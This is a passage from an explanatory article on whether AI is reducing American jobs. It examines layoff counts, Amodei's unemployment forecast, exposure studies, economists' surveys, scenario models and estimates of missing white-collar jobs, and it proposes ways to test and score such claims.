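| All US layoffs and discharges, typical month in 2023–2025 | about 1.7 million |

By Goldman's count, AI accounts for about 0.3 percent of American layoffs, and about 2 percent in the record month. In May, companies blamed AI for 40 percent of the job cuts Challenger counted, but Challenger counted only about 96,000 cuts. Most employers lay people off without a public announcement, and nobody knows how many of those layoffs involved AI.

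AI's capabilities can't easily explain the sharp drop from May to October, since the models improved over those months. A few large companies can account for most of the cuts in a single month, and the reasons they give can change with the business news. Market and economic conditions have now overtaken AI as the most common reason given for job cuts in 2026.

Companies may overstate AI's role in job cuts, which critics call "AI washing". A firm that hired 1,000 people too many during the pandemic would probably rather tell investors that AI has made it more efficient than admit the mistake. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has argued that until December 2025 AI could not do the jobs companies were cutting. That claim is too broad, since chatbots could already do many customer service and writing tasks, but many companies' earlier claims that AI was behind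 their cuts do deserve suspicion. Amazon, however, attributed a large round of cuts to reducing bureaucracy, even though it was investing heavily in AI.

A company can also dismiss people to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. If a company dismisses 200 salespeople to buy computer chips, AI is part of the reason, but this is not displacement, because no machine does their work.

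The same count may understate AI's effect because it leaves out people whom companies never hired. If 30 percent of a company's 500 customer service agents leave in a year and it replaces none of them, it has eliminated 150 jobs without laying anyone off. The ADP and government records suggest that this is the more common way for employers to cut junior jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a recent estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs, which also concerns slow hiring. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include such losses, put AI's net effect as of June at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs.

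Both kinds of error would remain even if every company answered honestly. As Kaplan argued about coal mines in 1937, an employer can explain a dismissal without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

Goldman also estimates that construction work related to data centers employs 319,000 more people than expected from the usual trend. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the construction figure measures a difference from a trend, while the layoff figure counts announced cuts and omits unfilled vacancies. Most of the construction jobs will also end when the data centers are finished.

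People who lose jobs in exposed occupations seem to have some of the same problems as the workers Lubin surveyed in 1928. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that they take about five weeks longer to find work, apparently compared with other laid-off people, and that those aged 35 and over are affected most. This does not conflict with the ADP results, because experienced workers can be less likely to lose a job than young people are to miss out on one, and still have more trouble if they do lose it.

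### Newer models and older data

As of December 2026, employers can buy models far more capable than those in most of these studies. The best models work for long periods without supervision, alone or in teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

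Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, built a system that produced a 65-page economics paper about six hours after receiving a short prompt, EconoTimes reports. Furman judged the paper not good enough for a mid-level journal. He also estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work for which the council had a staff of roughly 35. He thought meetings, testimony and persuading officials would be harder to automate.

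The Danish records end in December 2024, when most workers used AI by typing questions into a chatbot. The ADP records end in June 2026 and cover some months when newer systems were in use, but employers may take years to reorganize work around those systems. The effects have been small so far but could be larger later. The gap for young workers has been widening, but it may not keep growing or spread to older workers.

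Employers may also wait for a downturn before cutting jobs they have automated. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically done this. Morin's findings on concrete plants fit this pattern, since cheaper electricity clearly reduced employment only in the counties where the Depression was worst. The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT's release, so none of these studies can show what employers with access to AI would do in one.

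## Forecasts of AI unemployment and what they assume

The best-known forecast of AI unemployment comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), based on an interview that May, paraphrased his view that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent "in the next one to five years". Its only direct quotation from him with a figure for joblessness describes a possible future in which the economy grows 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant the unemployment rate, since about 40 percent of American adults already have no job, mostly because they are retired, studying or caring for someone.

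Amodei has since repeated the forecast but varied his explanation, according to Fortune (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

| Date | Amodei's statement |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years; AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" |
| May 2026 | If AI automates 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent can expand to fill people's time |
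| June 2026 | Lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" |

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, predicted in July 2026 that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year, according to Lichtenberg. His forecast and Amodei's could both be right, because Amodei's runs until May 2030.

### Scoring the forecast in 2030

Amodei's "could" gives no probability, so strictly speaking no outcome can prove him wrong. But most people have treated his statement as a prediction, and it can be scored as one. The short end of the range has passed, and unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026. The long end should stay at May 2030, because the deadline would never arrive if each repetition of the forecast started a new five-year period. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) was still reporting a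 five-year forecast in late November.

The forecast loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs does not imply the forecast rise in unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Raising unemployment from 4 to 10 percent means putting another 6 percent of the labor force out of work. If this came only from halving entry-level white-collar jobs, they would have to make up about 12 percent of all jobs, and nobody who lost one could find other work. Reaching 20 percent would require them to make up about 32 percent. In the ADP payroll records, workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations made up less than 6 percent of the sample. Some entry-level workers are older, but 20 percent unemployment would clearly require experienced workers to lose their jobs too, or a fall in spending to spread the losses.

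Axios did not define "entry-level". A reasonable measure would be the number of office jobs held by people in their first few years of work, compared with May 2025 and adjusted for the number of young people.

| Outcome by May 2030 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entry-level office jobs have halved, and unemployment has averaged at least 10 percent for a year, with the largest rise in exposed occupations | Success |
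| Entry-level office jobs have halved, but unemployment has stayed below 10 percent | Right about jobs, wrong about unemployment |
| Unemployment has averaged at least 10 percent, but has risen equally in all occupations | Probably a recession with other causes |
| Neither has happened | Failure |

The comparison between occupations matters because American unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and went higher in 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI.

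Other executives have predicted what AI will be able to do, and those predictions should be scored separately from forecasts of job loss. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that companies would probably have AI that year capable of working as a mid-level engineer. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was roughly right about its ability, though perhaps early. We still can't tell from this how many engineers those companies will employ. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects AI to affect every job, but he thinks workers are more likely to lose their jobs to someone who uses AI than to AI itself, according to Fortune (2025).

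### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to automation often look like forecasts of job losses. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They had asked machine-learning researchers whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend the answers to about 700. They estimated which jobs could technically be automated, and did not estimate how many would disappear.

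Ten years later, American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls, and unemployment had fallen from about 7 percent to about 4 percent. A 2016 study for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The estimate was based on the tasks individual workers did, which vary a good deal within an occupation.

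Newer estimates also start from tasks. A widely used 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Anthropic gives the example of teaching, where AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. Measures based on actual use are lower. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) reports that use was only a fraction of what the tools could handle.

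Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses nursing to show why exposure to AI and job losses differ. AI might chart a patient's vital signs and order supplies on its own, and help a nurse with discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. AI may also create work, such as checking how well an AI system prioritizes incoming patients.

Suppose a hospital has 100 nurses who spend 40 percent of their time on exposed tasks. It uses AI for half of that work, and in three-quarters of those cases the AI needs no nurse. The saving is:

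40% × ½ × ¾ = 15% of nurses' time

If the hospital provided only the same amount of care, it could employ 85 nurses instead of 100. But checking the AI might take up some of the saved time, and an understaffed hospital might spend the rest on patients. Some wards also need a nurse all night, however little charting there is. So an exposure of 40 percent could lead to 15 fewer nurses, no change, or, if cheaper care brings in more patients, more nurses.

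### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" who had excelled in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated the likelihood of three scenarios for AI ability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

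On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent. The survey also asked about the labor force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, which was about 62 percent at the time.

| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
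|---|---|---|
| Participation in 2030 | 61% | about 59% |
| Participation in 2050 | 58% | 55% |
| Unemployed share of the labor force in 2030 | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployed share of the labor force in 2050 | 5% | 6% |

Even with rapid progress, the typical economist expected unemployment far below Amodei's range. Most of the effect would appear as lower labor force participation, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation by 2050 under rapid progress, about 10 million people, to AI. Much of the rest comes from an aging population.

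The range around these medians is wide. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45 percent. The experts' disagreements about the long run came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how quickly AI would improve.

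Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, although the researchers adjusted the economists' answers for differences in experience and location. The survey's scenarios are also already out of date. AI can finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so its programming ability is close to or past the slow scenario's level for 2030. Robots may still be behind that level, but the 39 percent chance of slow progress now looks too high. Lowering it would not bring the economists' forecast close to Amodei's, because they expected only 6 percent unemployment even with rapid progress. They mainly expected businesses to adopt AI slowly, as businesses had with electricity and personal computers.

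Economists also did not expect occupations exposed to AI to shrink more than others. Karger and colleagues compared forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 with the exposure scores from Eloundou's study and found no relationship, though the sample was small.

### If AI can do the new jobs too

Paul Douglas's theory of compensation assumes that when people spend the money machines save them, the firms that receive it hire workers. If AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, those firms may buy more computing power instead, which would undermine compensation even if total spending stayed high. Amodei's description of AI as a general substitute for labor implies this argument.

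Optimists reply that similar warnings have proved wrong before. *Don't fear AI*, in the Natchitoches Times, compares Amodei with Keynes in the 1930s. Econlib cites Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book *The End of Work*, which suggested that machines could eventually eliminate two-thirds of existing jobs, and notes that computer occupations now employ almost 4.8 million Americans. It also notes that Amazon has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million employees. Amazon's growth is weak evidence about total employment, because some of that growth took business from other shops.

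The historical record is good evidence against assuming that displaced workers will never find new jobs. It is weaker evidence about a machine that could also do the new jobs, because earlier machines could not. An electric loom could replace a weaver, but it could not do the typing job she might take next. Whether AI differs in this way depends on several premises.

**Breadth.** Office, professional, management and sales occupations employ about 62 percent of American workers, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The rest mostly do physical or personal work. If AI lets architects and planning offices approve more buildings, demand for construction workers rises. McCrory also found no occupation on the government's list in which Claude handled every task. But an occupation can survive even if most of its workers lose their jobs. If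 AI does 90 percent of the work, each person can produce ten times as much, so employment stays the same only if customers buy ten times as much.

Moving into physical work is also difficult. In the years before the pandemic, only 19 percent of unemployed people from office and professional occupations who found a job took one outside those occupations. Among managers and professionals, the share was 10 percent.

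A person can benefit from trading with a machine that is better at everything. A reader of the Econlib article gave the example of a person who can make 6 shirts or 3 hammers and a partner who can make 24 shirts or 5 hammers. The person gives up 2 shirts for each hammer they make, and the partner gives up 4.8. Both gain if they trade at 3 shirts per hammer, because the person can make 3 hammers and exchange them for 9 shirts instead of making 6, and the partner gives up 3 shirts for each hammer instead of 4.8.

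This argument shows that useful work could remain, but not that it would pay enough to live on. The shirt maker can get another robot to make the hammers if it costs less to run than the person's wage. A bookkeeper cannot charge $200 a day for work that AI does equally well for $5. Employers would still hire people at a low enough wage, but people might not accept it.

The successful machines Jerome studied took 7 to 22 years from first trial to the end of rapid growth, which gave many workers time to retire and young people time to choose other work. saanyaojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarizes Amodei's argument that slow adoption only delays the problem. If established companies hesitate to adopt AI, new ones that need far fewer employees could replace them. This is plausible for software and consulting, where a new firm needs little equipment, but less so for hospitals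 or schools, which have buildings, licenses and long relationships with the people they serve.

**Demand for human work.** People may prefer a human teacher, nurse or waiter even when a machine is available. Another Econlib reader pointed out that few people would have predicted the information age would create so many barista jobs. The economists in Karger's survey expected the strongest growth among personal service workers, care workers and health professionals. A preference for human workers can protect jobs even from very capable AI, but customers need enough income to pay for their services, and displaced office workers would compete for these jobs.

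**Computing power and energy.** If chips and electricity are scarce, companies will use AI where it earns the most and leave other work to people. Economists in the survey cited shortages of energy, chips and data centers as reasons to expect slower growth. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) examines what happens if computing power keeps growing and AI can do all economically valuable work. In that case, people may still have jobs, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero. Scarce computing power therefore matters most during the transition.

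### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, McCrory and colleagues modeled the transition for the Anthropic Institute. In their model, workers who lose office and professional jobs to AI have to look for other work, mostly in occupations AI does not directly affect. The model uses the same multiplication as the nursing example, then subtracts any new tasks that AI creates for people.

| Assumptions and results for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
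|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Tasks automated | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Change in office and professional employment | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

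Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range. It requires businesses to increase their use of AI from about 10 percent of the work it can help with in mid-2026 to 60 percent by 2030. It also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, which optimists dispute. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. Assuming no new tasks therefore departs from experience, though they had already become scarcer before modern AI.

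Korinek and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and put the answers about AI into the model. The median result was 4.6 percent unemployment in 2030. This is only partly a public forecast, because respondents gave their views on AI's abilities and use and on how long displaced workers would search for jobs, while the model supplied the rest of the economics. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for the calculation.

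The model leaves out recessions and the possibility that displaced workers cut their spending and cause further layoffs, as Keynes's theory would suggest. Including these could raise projected unemployment. The model also omits the extra demand from building data centers, which would lower unemployment, and rapid progress in robotics. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed an early draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible.

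Current data cannot show which scenario is correct, because all three start from the same level of AI use in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists expect the path to become clearer in the next year or two.

### Lower wages or fewer jobs

The same drop in demand for office workers can reduce either their pay or their employment. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how quickly wages adjust. The table compares office and professional wages with what they would have been without AI.

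| How wages adjust | Office and professional wages | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 3.1% |
| Half the gap closes in a year | −11.5% | 11.9% |
| Half the gap closes in about seven years | +2.8% | 15.2% |

AI's abilities and use are the same in every row, yet unemployment ranges from below its current level to almost four times that level. A forecast of AI unemployment is therefore partly a forecast of how employers set pay. Slichter and Kaldor raised the same issue in the 1930s, when they treated wages that were slow to adjust as an obstacle to re-employment. Korinek and colleagues chose the middle assumption about wages because employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, although people who change jobs often accept less.

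Average wages can also hide opposite changes. In the main version of the extreme scenario, wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI, because workers there become scarce. The average wage is about 10 percent higher, but total labor income hardly changes because fewer people have jobs. Nearly all of the gain in national income goes to the owners of capital.

The effect on wages depends on how easily businesses can add equipment, including computing power. If adding equipment is difficult, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher. Each scenario fixes how much work AI does, so scarcity raises the income of equipment owners without returning any tasks to people. A real company that could not get enough computing power might keep more staff, so scarcity could still protect workers.

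If wages adjusted immediately, office and professional workers would earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI, yet Amodei's unemployment forecast would still be wrong. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2030 should therefore record pay in occupations exposed to AI and the share of adults with jobs, as well as the unemployment rate.

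## Testing a claim that technology is destroying jobs

Forecasts like Amodei's are hard to score because they give no probability. Claims about current or imminent job losses can mislead even when their numbers are sound. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in the McKinsey study *Workforce in motion* that roughly 11 million Americans in declining occupations may have to change jobs, but they also think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. A headline announcing 11 million lost jobs would therefore present a gross loss as a net one.

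Seven errors that exaggerate job losses turn up in both periods.

| Error | Interwar instance | Present instance | Data that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a spectacular case as typical | Scott's ratios of men to machines | Applying Furman's estimate, that ten people with AI could do the analysis of 35, to all offices | How many people do that task, and how many employers use the technology |
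| Choosing a flattering base year | Green's comparison with 1919 | Measuring office jobs from their peak in April 2023 | Results for several starting dates |
| Reporting gross loss as net loss | Green's 25,000 men replaced by shoe machines, in an industry that was growing in the long run | Reporting McKinsey's 11 million job changes as lost jobs | Jobs created over the same period |
| Accepting a stated cause as the cause | A firm's financial reasons for closing, when a rival's machine had undercut it | Layoffs that companies attribute to AI | Employment at similar firms without the technology |
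| Blaming technology for a general downturn | The technocrats' forecast of 25 million unemployed | Blaming AI for the whole hiring slump, which also hurt young people without degrees | Total output, and employment where few people use the technology |
| Treating technical ability as an adoption date | Planting the whole wheat crop with the best plows | Reading Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as a forecast of job losses | The share of employers using the technology, and how fast it grows |
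| Predicting without a date or measure | Scott's 20 million unemployed "before long" | Amodei's "could", with no definition of "entry-level" | A population, a number, a deadline and a probability |

Some of these checks take only a few minutes, such as looking up which industries lost jobs. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a breakdown of the official figures, shows that restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs that month. Professional and business services, which include many of the offices most exposed to AI, gained 17,000.

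Exposure rankings are also easy to compare with later employment. They usually put managers, financial analysts and lawyers near the top, often above filing and data-entry clerks. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research organization, checked them against government data. According to Fast Company Middle East's *AI was supposed to put white-collar professionals at risk*, which describes his check, a different group of workers was shrinking fast.

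### Errors that make losses look harmless

People who doubt that technology is destroying jobs also make mistakes, such as using a good national average to dismiss losses in a particular group. In 1929 the Committee on Recent Economic Changes believed that the country had suffered little, although many of the factory workers Lubin traced had spent months looking for jobs. Today, someone might cite 4.0 percent unemployment as proof that graduates in exposed majors are doing fine, although *Graduating into Disruption* found that they had become less likely to find work.

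Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) gives an example from the 2000s of national figures hiding job losses in one sector. In 2006, unemployment averaged 4.6 percent and the country had millions more jobs than in 2000, but factories had 3 million fewer. Many of the people who lost factory jobs retired early, stayed unemployed or took lower-paid work. Competition from China and offshoring caused much of the loss, so this was not mainly technological unemployment, but national figures can hide losses from technology in the same way.

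The arithmetic is similar for office work now. Finance, information, and professional and business services provide about 22 percent of American jobs. From April 2023 to June 2026, employment in these sectors fell by 2 percent while employment in all other sectors grew by 3.7 percent, so total employment rose by about 2.4 percent. Because the total doesn't show these losses, researchers need to follow the people at risk by age, occupation and place, and record their pay and time without work.

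An early null result also does not prove that a technology is safe for workers. An observer in 1930 could have concluded that dial telephones were harmless to operators, because the industry employed more operators than in 1920. Over the next ten years, most of the young women's switchboard jobs disappeared. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, quotes a current headline that calls the "AI Job Apocalypse" a "complete fantasy", but four years of data cannot support a claim that absolute.

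Interpreting a study that finds no effect on jobs requires knowing how large an effect it could have missed and how much employers were using the technology at the time. Suppose a study finds that AI changed employment in an occupation by zero, give or take 2 percent, when AI did 5 percent of the work. If the effect grows in proportion to use, the same result is consistent with a 12 percent loss once AI does 30 percent of the work. The study still rules out a large loss so far, but further findings of no effect as use grows would be much more reassuring.

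Finally, displaced workers may not find new jobs in the future just because they did in the past. Labor Secretary Davis believed in 1927 that new industries had always taken in displaced workers in the long run, and some optimists now dismiss Amodei's warning because earlier ones failed. But finding new work depended on which other jobs were available. When telephone companies stopped hiring young women, some became typists and secretaries instead. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* explains that for more than a century, machines took over manual tasks while white-collar occupations gained. Bryan Seegmiller, a finance professor at Northwestern University, and his colleagues predict that AI will reverse this and lower the relative demand for white-collar work within five to ten years.

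Their model's prediction may be wrong, and relative demand can fall even as the number of jobs grows. But anyone who expects other occupations to absorb displaced workers should name the occupations that will hire and check whether those workers can enter them. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven of the workers who need new jobs could move with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

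### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to Irwin and Brown, the report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Extending the 2005 to 2019 employment trend gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs today, while the actual total is about 31.9 million.

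A company can have "missing" jobs in this sense even while it grows. Suppose it had 100 employees in 2019 and had been growing by 2 percent a year. On that trend, it would have about 115 employees seven years later. If it has only 105, ten jobs are missing, even though it has added five and dismissed nobody.

The number of these jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 or so in the estimate are jobs that the trend predicted but employers never added. The table applies all ten tests to the estimate.

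| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical case? | Yes. It covers about 32 million jobs, so a few companies cannot drive the result |
| Fair base period? | Uncertain. Other periods give very different gaps |
| Gross or net? | Net, but only for white-collar jobs. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023 |
| Stated cause? | It does not depend on employers' explanations |
| General downturn? | No. Output and other employment grew, though office employers had troubles of their own |
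| Ability or adoption? | ChatGPT was five months old when employment peaked, so few firms had reorganized around it |
| Date and measure? | Clear for the gap, but there is no figure for AI's share of it |
| Calm average? | The total does not show which workers missed out |
| Early null? | A smaller gap next year would not prove that AI is harmless |
| Past absorption? | Different people may have taken the 4.4 million other jobs |

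The estimate passes most of the tests that Scott's ratios failed. Its main weaknesses are that it depends on the choice of trend and does not show that AI caused the shortfall. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

### Redrawing the trend

Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* made a similar calculation with data up to February 2026 and found a gap twice as large. It fitted a trend to monthly employment in the three white-collar sectors from January 2015 to December 2019, when employment grew by 1.9 percent a year, and extended that trend from the December 2019 level.

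The base period does not explain the whole difference, because the two estimates do not cover the same jobs. The official figures that Wolf Street reports put Levanon's three sectors at 34.4 million jobs in November 2026, about 2.5 million more than the total in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. To see the effect of the trend alone, we can keep Levanon's sectors and change only the growth rate. His figures imply that they had roughly 33.2 million jobs at the end of 2019, almost seven years earlier:

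expected jobs = 33.2 million × (1 + yearly growth)^6.9

| Yearly growth after 2019 | Jobs expected in November 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.4 million | none |
| 1.0% | 35.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 1.5% | 36.8 million | 2.4 million |
| 1.9% | 37.8 million | 3.4 million |

Levanon considers 1.9 percent a normal rate because it held steady for five years, across several sectors and through changes in interest rates. But unemployment was falling throughout those years, and employers cannot keep hiring from a shrinking pool of people without work. The period from 2005 to 2019 is probably a fairer baseline because it includes a deep recession as well as two expansions. In *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, Hobijn and Sahin studied an earlier claim that total employment was more than five million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. They called it a misinterpretation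 of the data.

A third estimate uses the decade before April 2023 as its base period, when the three sectors gained an average of 49,000 jobs a month, according to Axios. If they had continued at that pace from their April 2023 peak, they would have added 2.1 million jobs by November 2026. Instead they lost about 700,000, a gap of 2.8 million. This estimate is the least reliable of the three because it treats the top of a hiring boom as normal.

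Whether there was a hiring boom also depends on the trend assumed. Levanon argues that banks, insurers, consultants and law firms did not over-hire, because white-collar employment had only returned to its trend by late 2022. But if the trend is growth of 1 percent a year, the three sectors had about 750,000 more jobs than expected in April 2023, close to the number they have lost since. The end of over-hiring could then explain the fall, but employment would still be 1.2 million jobs below that trend.

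Levanon also takes the widening gap as a sign of lasting change, since he would expect temporary causes to fade. But his trend line rises by about 700,000 jobs a year, so the gap widens by that much each year employment stays flat. Employment was nearly flat in the year to November 2026. Professional and business services gained 197,000 jobs, while information lost 109,000 and finance lost 103,000, for a net loss of 15,000.

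### Rival causes

Several other changes could have reduced office employment, and each should leave a different pattern in the data.

| Possible cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| End of pandemic over-hiring | The largest falls where employers hired most in 2021 and 2022 |
| Higher interest rates | The largest falls in lending and real estate, with a recovery as rates drop |
| Lost federal contracts | Falls at government contractors in 2025 and 2026 |
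| Changes in classification | Workers doing the same jobs at workplaces in another official category |
| Cuts in anticipation of AI | Less hiring before employers use AI |
| AI already in use | The largest falls at firms that use AI most, beginning after they adopt it |

Wolf Street provides some evidence for several of these explanations. Mortgage lending collapsed starting in 2022, some contractors lost federal work, and many information-sector workers moved to similar jobs at workplaces classified in other sectors.

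The timing also points to causes besides AI. Figures from the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) show that employment in the information sector peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 11 percent by April 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same November, too late to have caused the first losses. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also reports that the white-collar decline began long before AI threatened more widespread job losses.

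Levanon reasonably argues that technology companies don't explain the whole gap, since the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of it. But that share understates the effect of over-hiring in technology, because official statistics classify each workplace by its main activity, and many technology jobs fall under professional and business services.

Levanon's *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core* shows that output in these sectors kept rising after 2022 while employment flattened or fell. Weak demand is therefore an unlikely explanation for the employment trend. The pattern doesn't establish that AI is the cause, because output per worker also rises when a firm dismisses surplus staff.

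The best evidence in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* that AI is reducing entry-level hiring may be its figures on job advertisements. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year ending June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. If the share in those industries were normally 20 percent, it would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. The change is small, and the average includes the hiring boom, when employers may have been unusually willing to take beginners.

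### A comparison that would isolate AI

A better comparison would hold these other causes constant, as the November 2025 version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for changes that affect a whole firm. Suppose a hospital loses a federal grant and then employs 10 percent fewer young nursing assistants and 25 percent fewer young billing clerks. The lost grant affects both groups, so comparing them within the hospital measures only how much worse the clerks did. There are 17 percent fewer clerks than there would be if their number had also fallen by 10 percent (75/90 = 0.83). By this method, young workers in exposed occupations had a relative decline in employment of 16 percent across the firms in the payroll data.

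The hospital might still have cut clerks for other reasons, such as having hired too many in 2022. To rule this out, researchers would need employers to adopt AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their staffing, as similar cities switched to dial telephones years apart. A software company could run such a test by giving an AI assistant to a random half of its business customers in January and to the other half a year later.

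Suppose that office employment then grew by 2 percentage points less in the half that got the assistant first, and that firms using similar tools have 40 percent of white-collar jobs. The implied loss is:

2% × 40% × 31.9 million ≈ 255,000 jobs

That would be about 17 percent of the 1.5 million. The figure would leave out firms that stopped hiring because they expected to use AI later, as well as jobs that AI users took from competitors or created for their suppliers. Researchers could look for some of these effects by comparing whole cities or industries where many firms adopted AI early with those where few did.

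### A model forecast

The payroll study offers a good basis for a forecast because it already has a population, a measure and a comparison group.

| Part | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Population | Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations, at the fixed set of firms in the ADP study |
| Outcome | Their employment is at least 25 percent lower than if it had grown since November 2022 like that of other workers their age |
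| Date | June 2028, according to the first figures published for that month |
| Counterfactual | Without AI, the gap would be no larger than the 19 percent of June 2026 |
| Probability | 60 percent |

The gap grew from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 28 percent by June 2028, so the forecast allows for some slowing. Employers could run out of junior jobs that are easy to automate, or start hiring beginners again because they need experienced staff later. The forecast's probability is no higher than 60 percent because of these possibilities.

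The gap could also reach 25 percent for reasons other than AI, such as a recession that hits office employers hardest. A claim that AI caused the increase therefore needs a separate test of whether the gap widened mainly at firms that use AI heavily and much less at similar firms that barely use it. If the gap has a 60 percent chance of reaching 25 percent, and a 70 percent chance of showing this pattern if it does, the probability of both is 0.60 × 0.70, or 42 percent. A forecast that AI will cause the wider gap should use 42 percent rather than 60.

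A forecast should specify which release of the data will decide it, because agencies revise their figures. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Professional and Business Services (USPBS)* (2026) put employment in that sector at 22,517,000 for December 2025. By May the bureau had lowered the figure by 145,000. Revisions can even turn a loss into a gain. The St. Louis Fed's *All Employees, Professional and Business Services (USPBS)* (2026), which preserves earlier releases, shows a loss of 9,000 jobs between August and September 2026. A month later the bureau reported a gain of 8,000 for the same period.

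Forecasters can score a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 60 percent forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 percent always scores 0.25. A single result is little evidence of a forecaster's judgment, but over many forecasts, events that the forecaster gives a 60 percent chance should happen about six times in ten.
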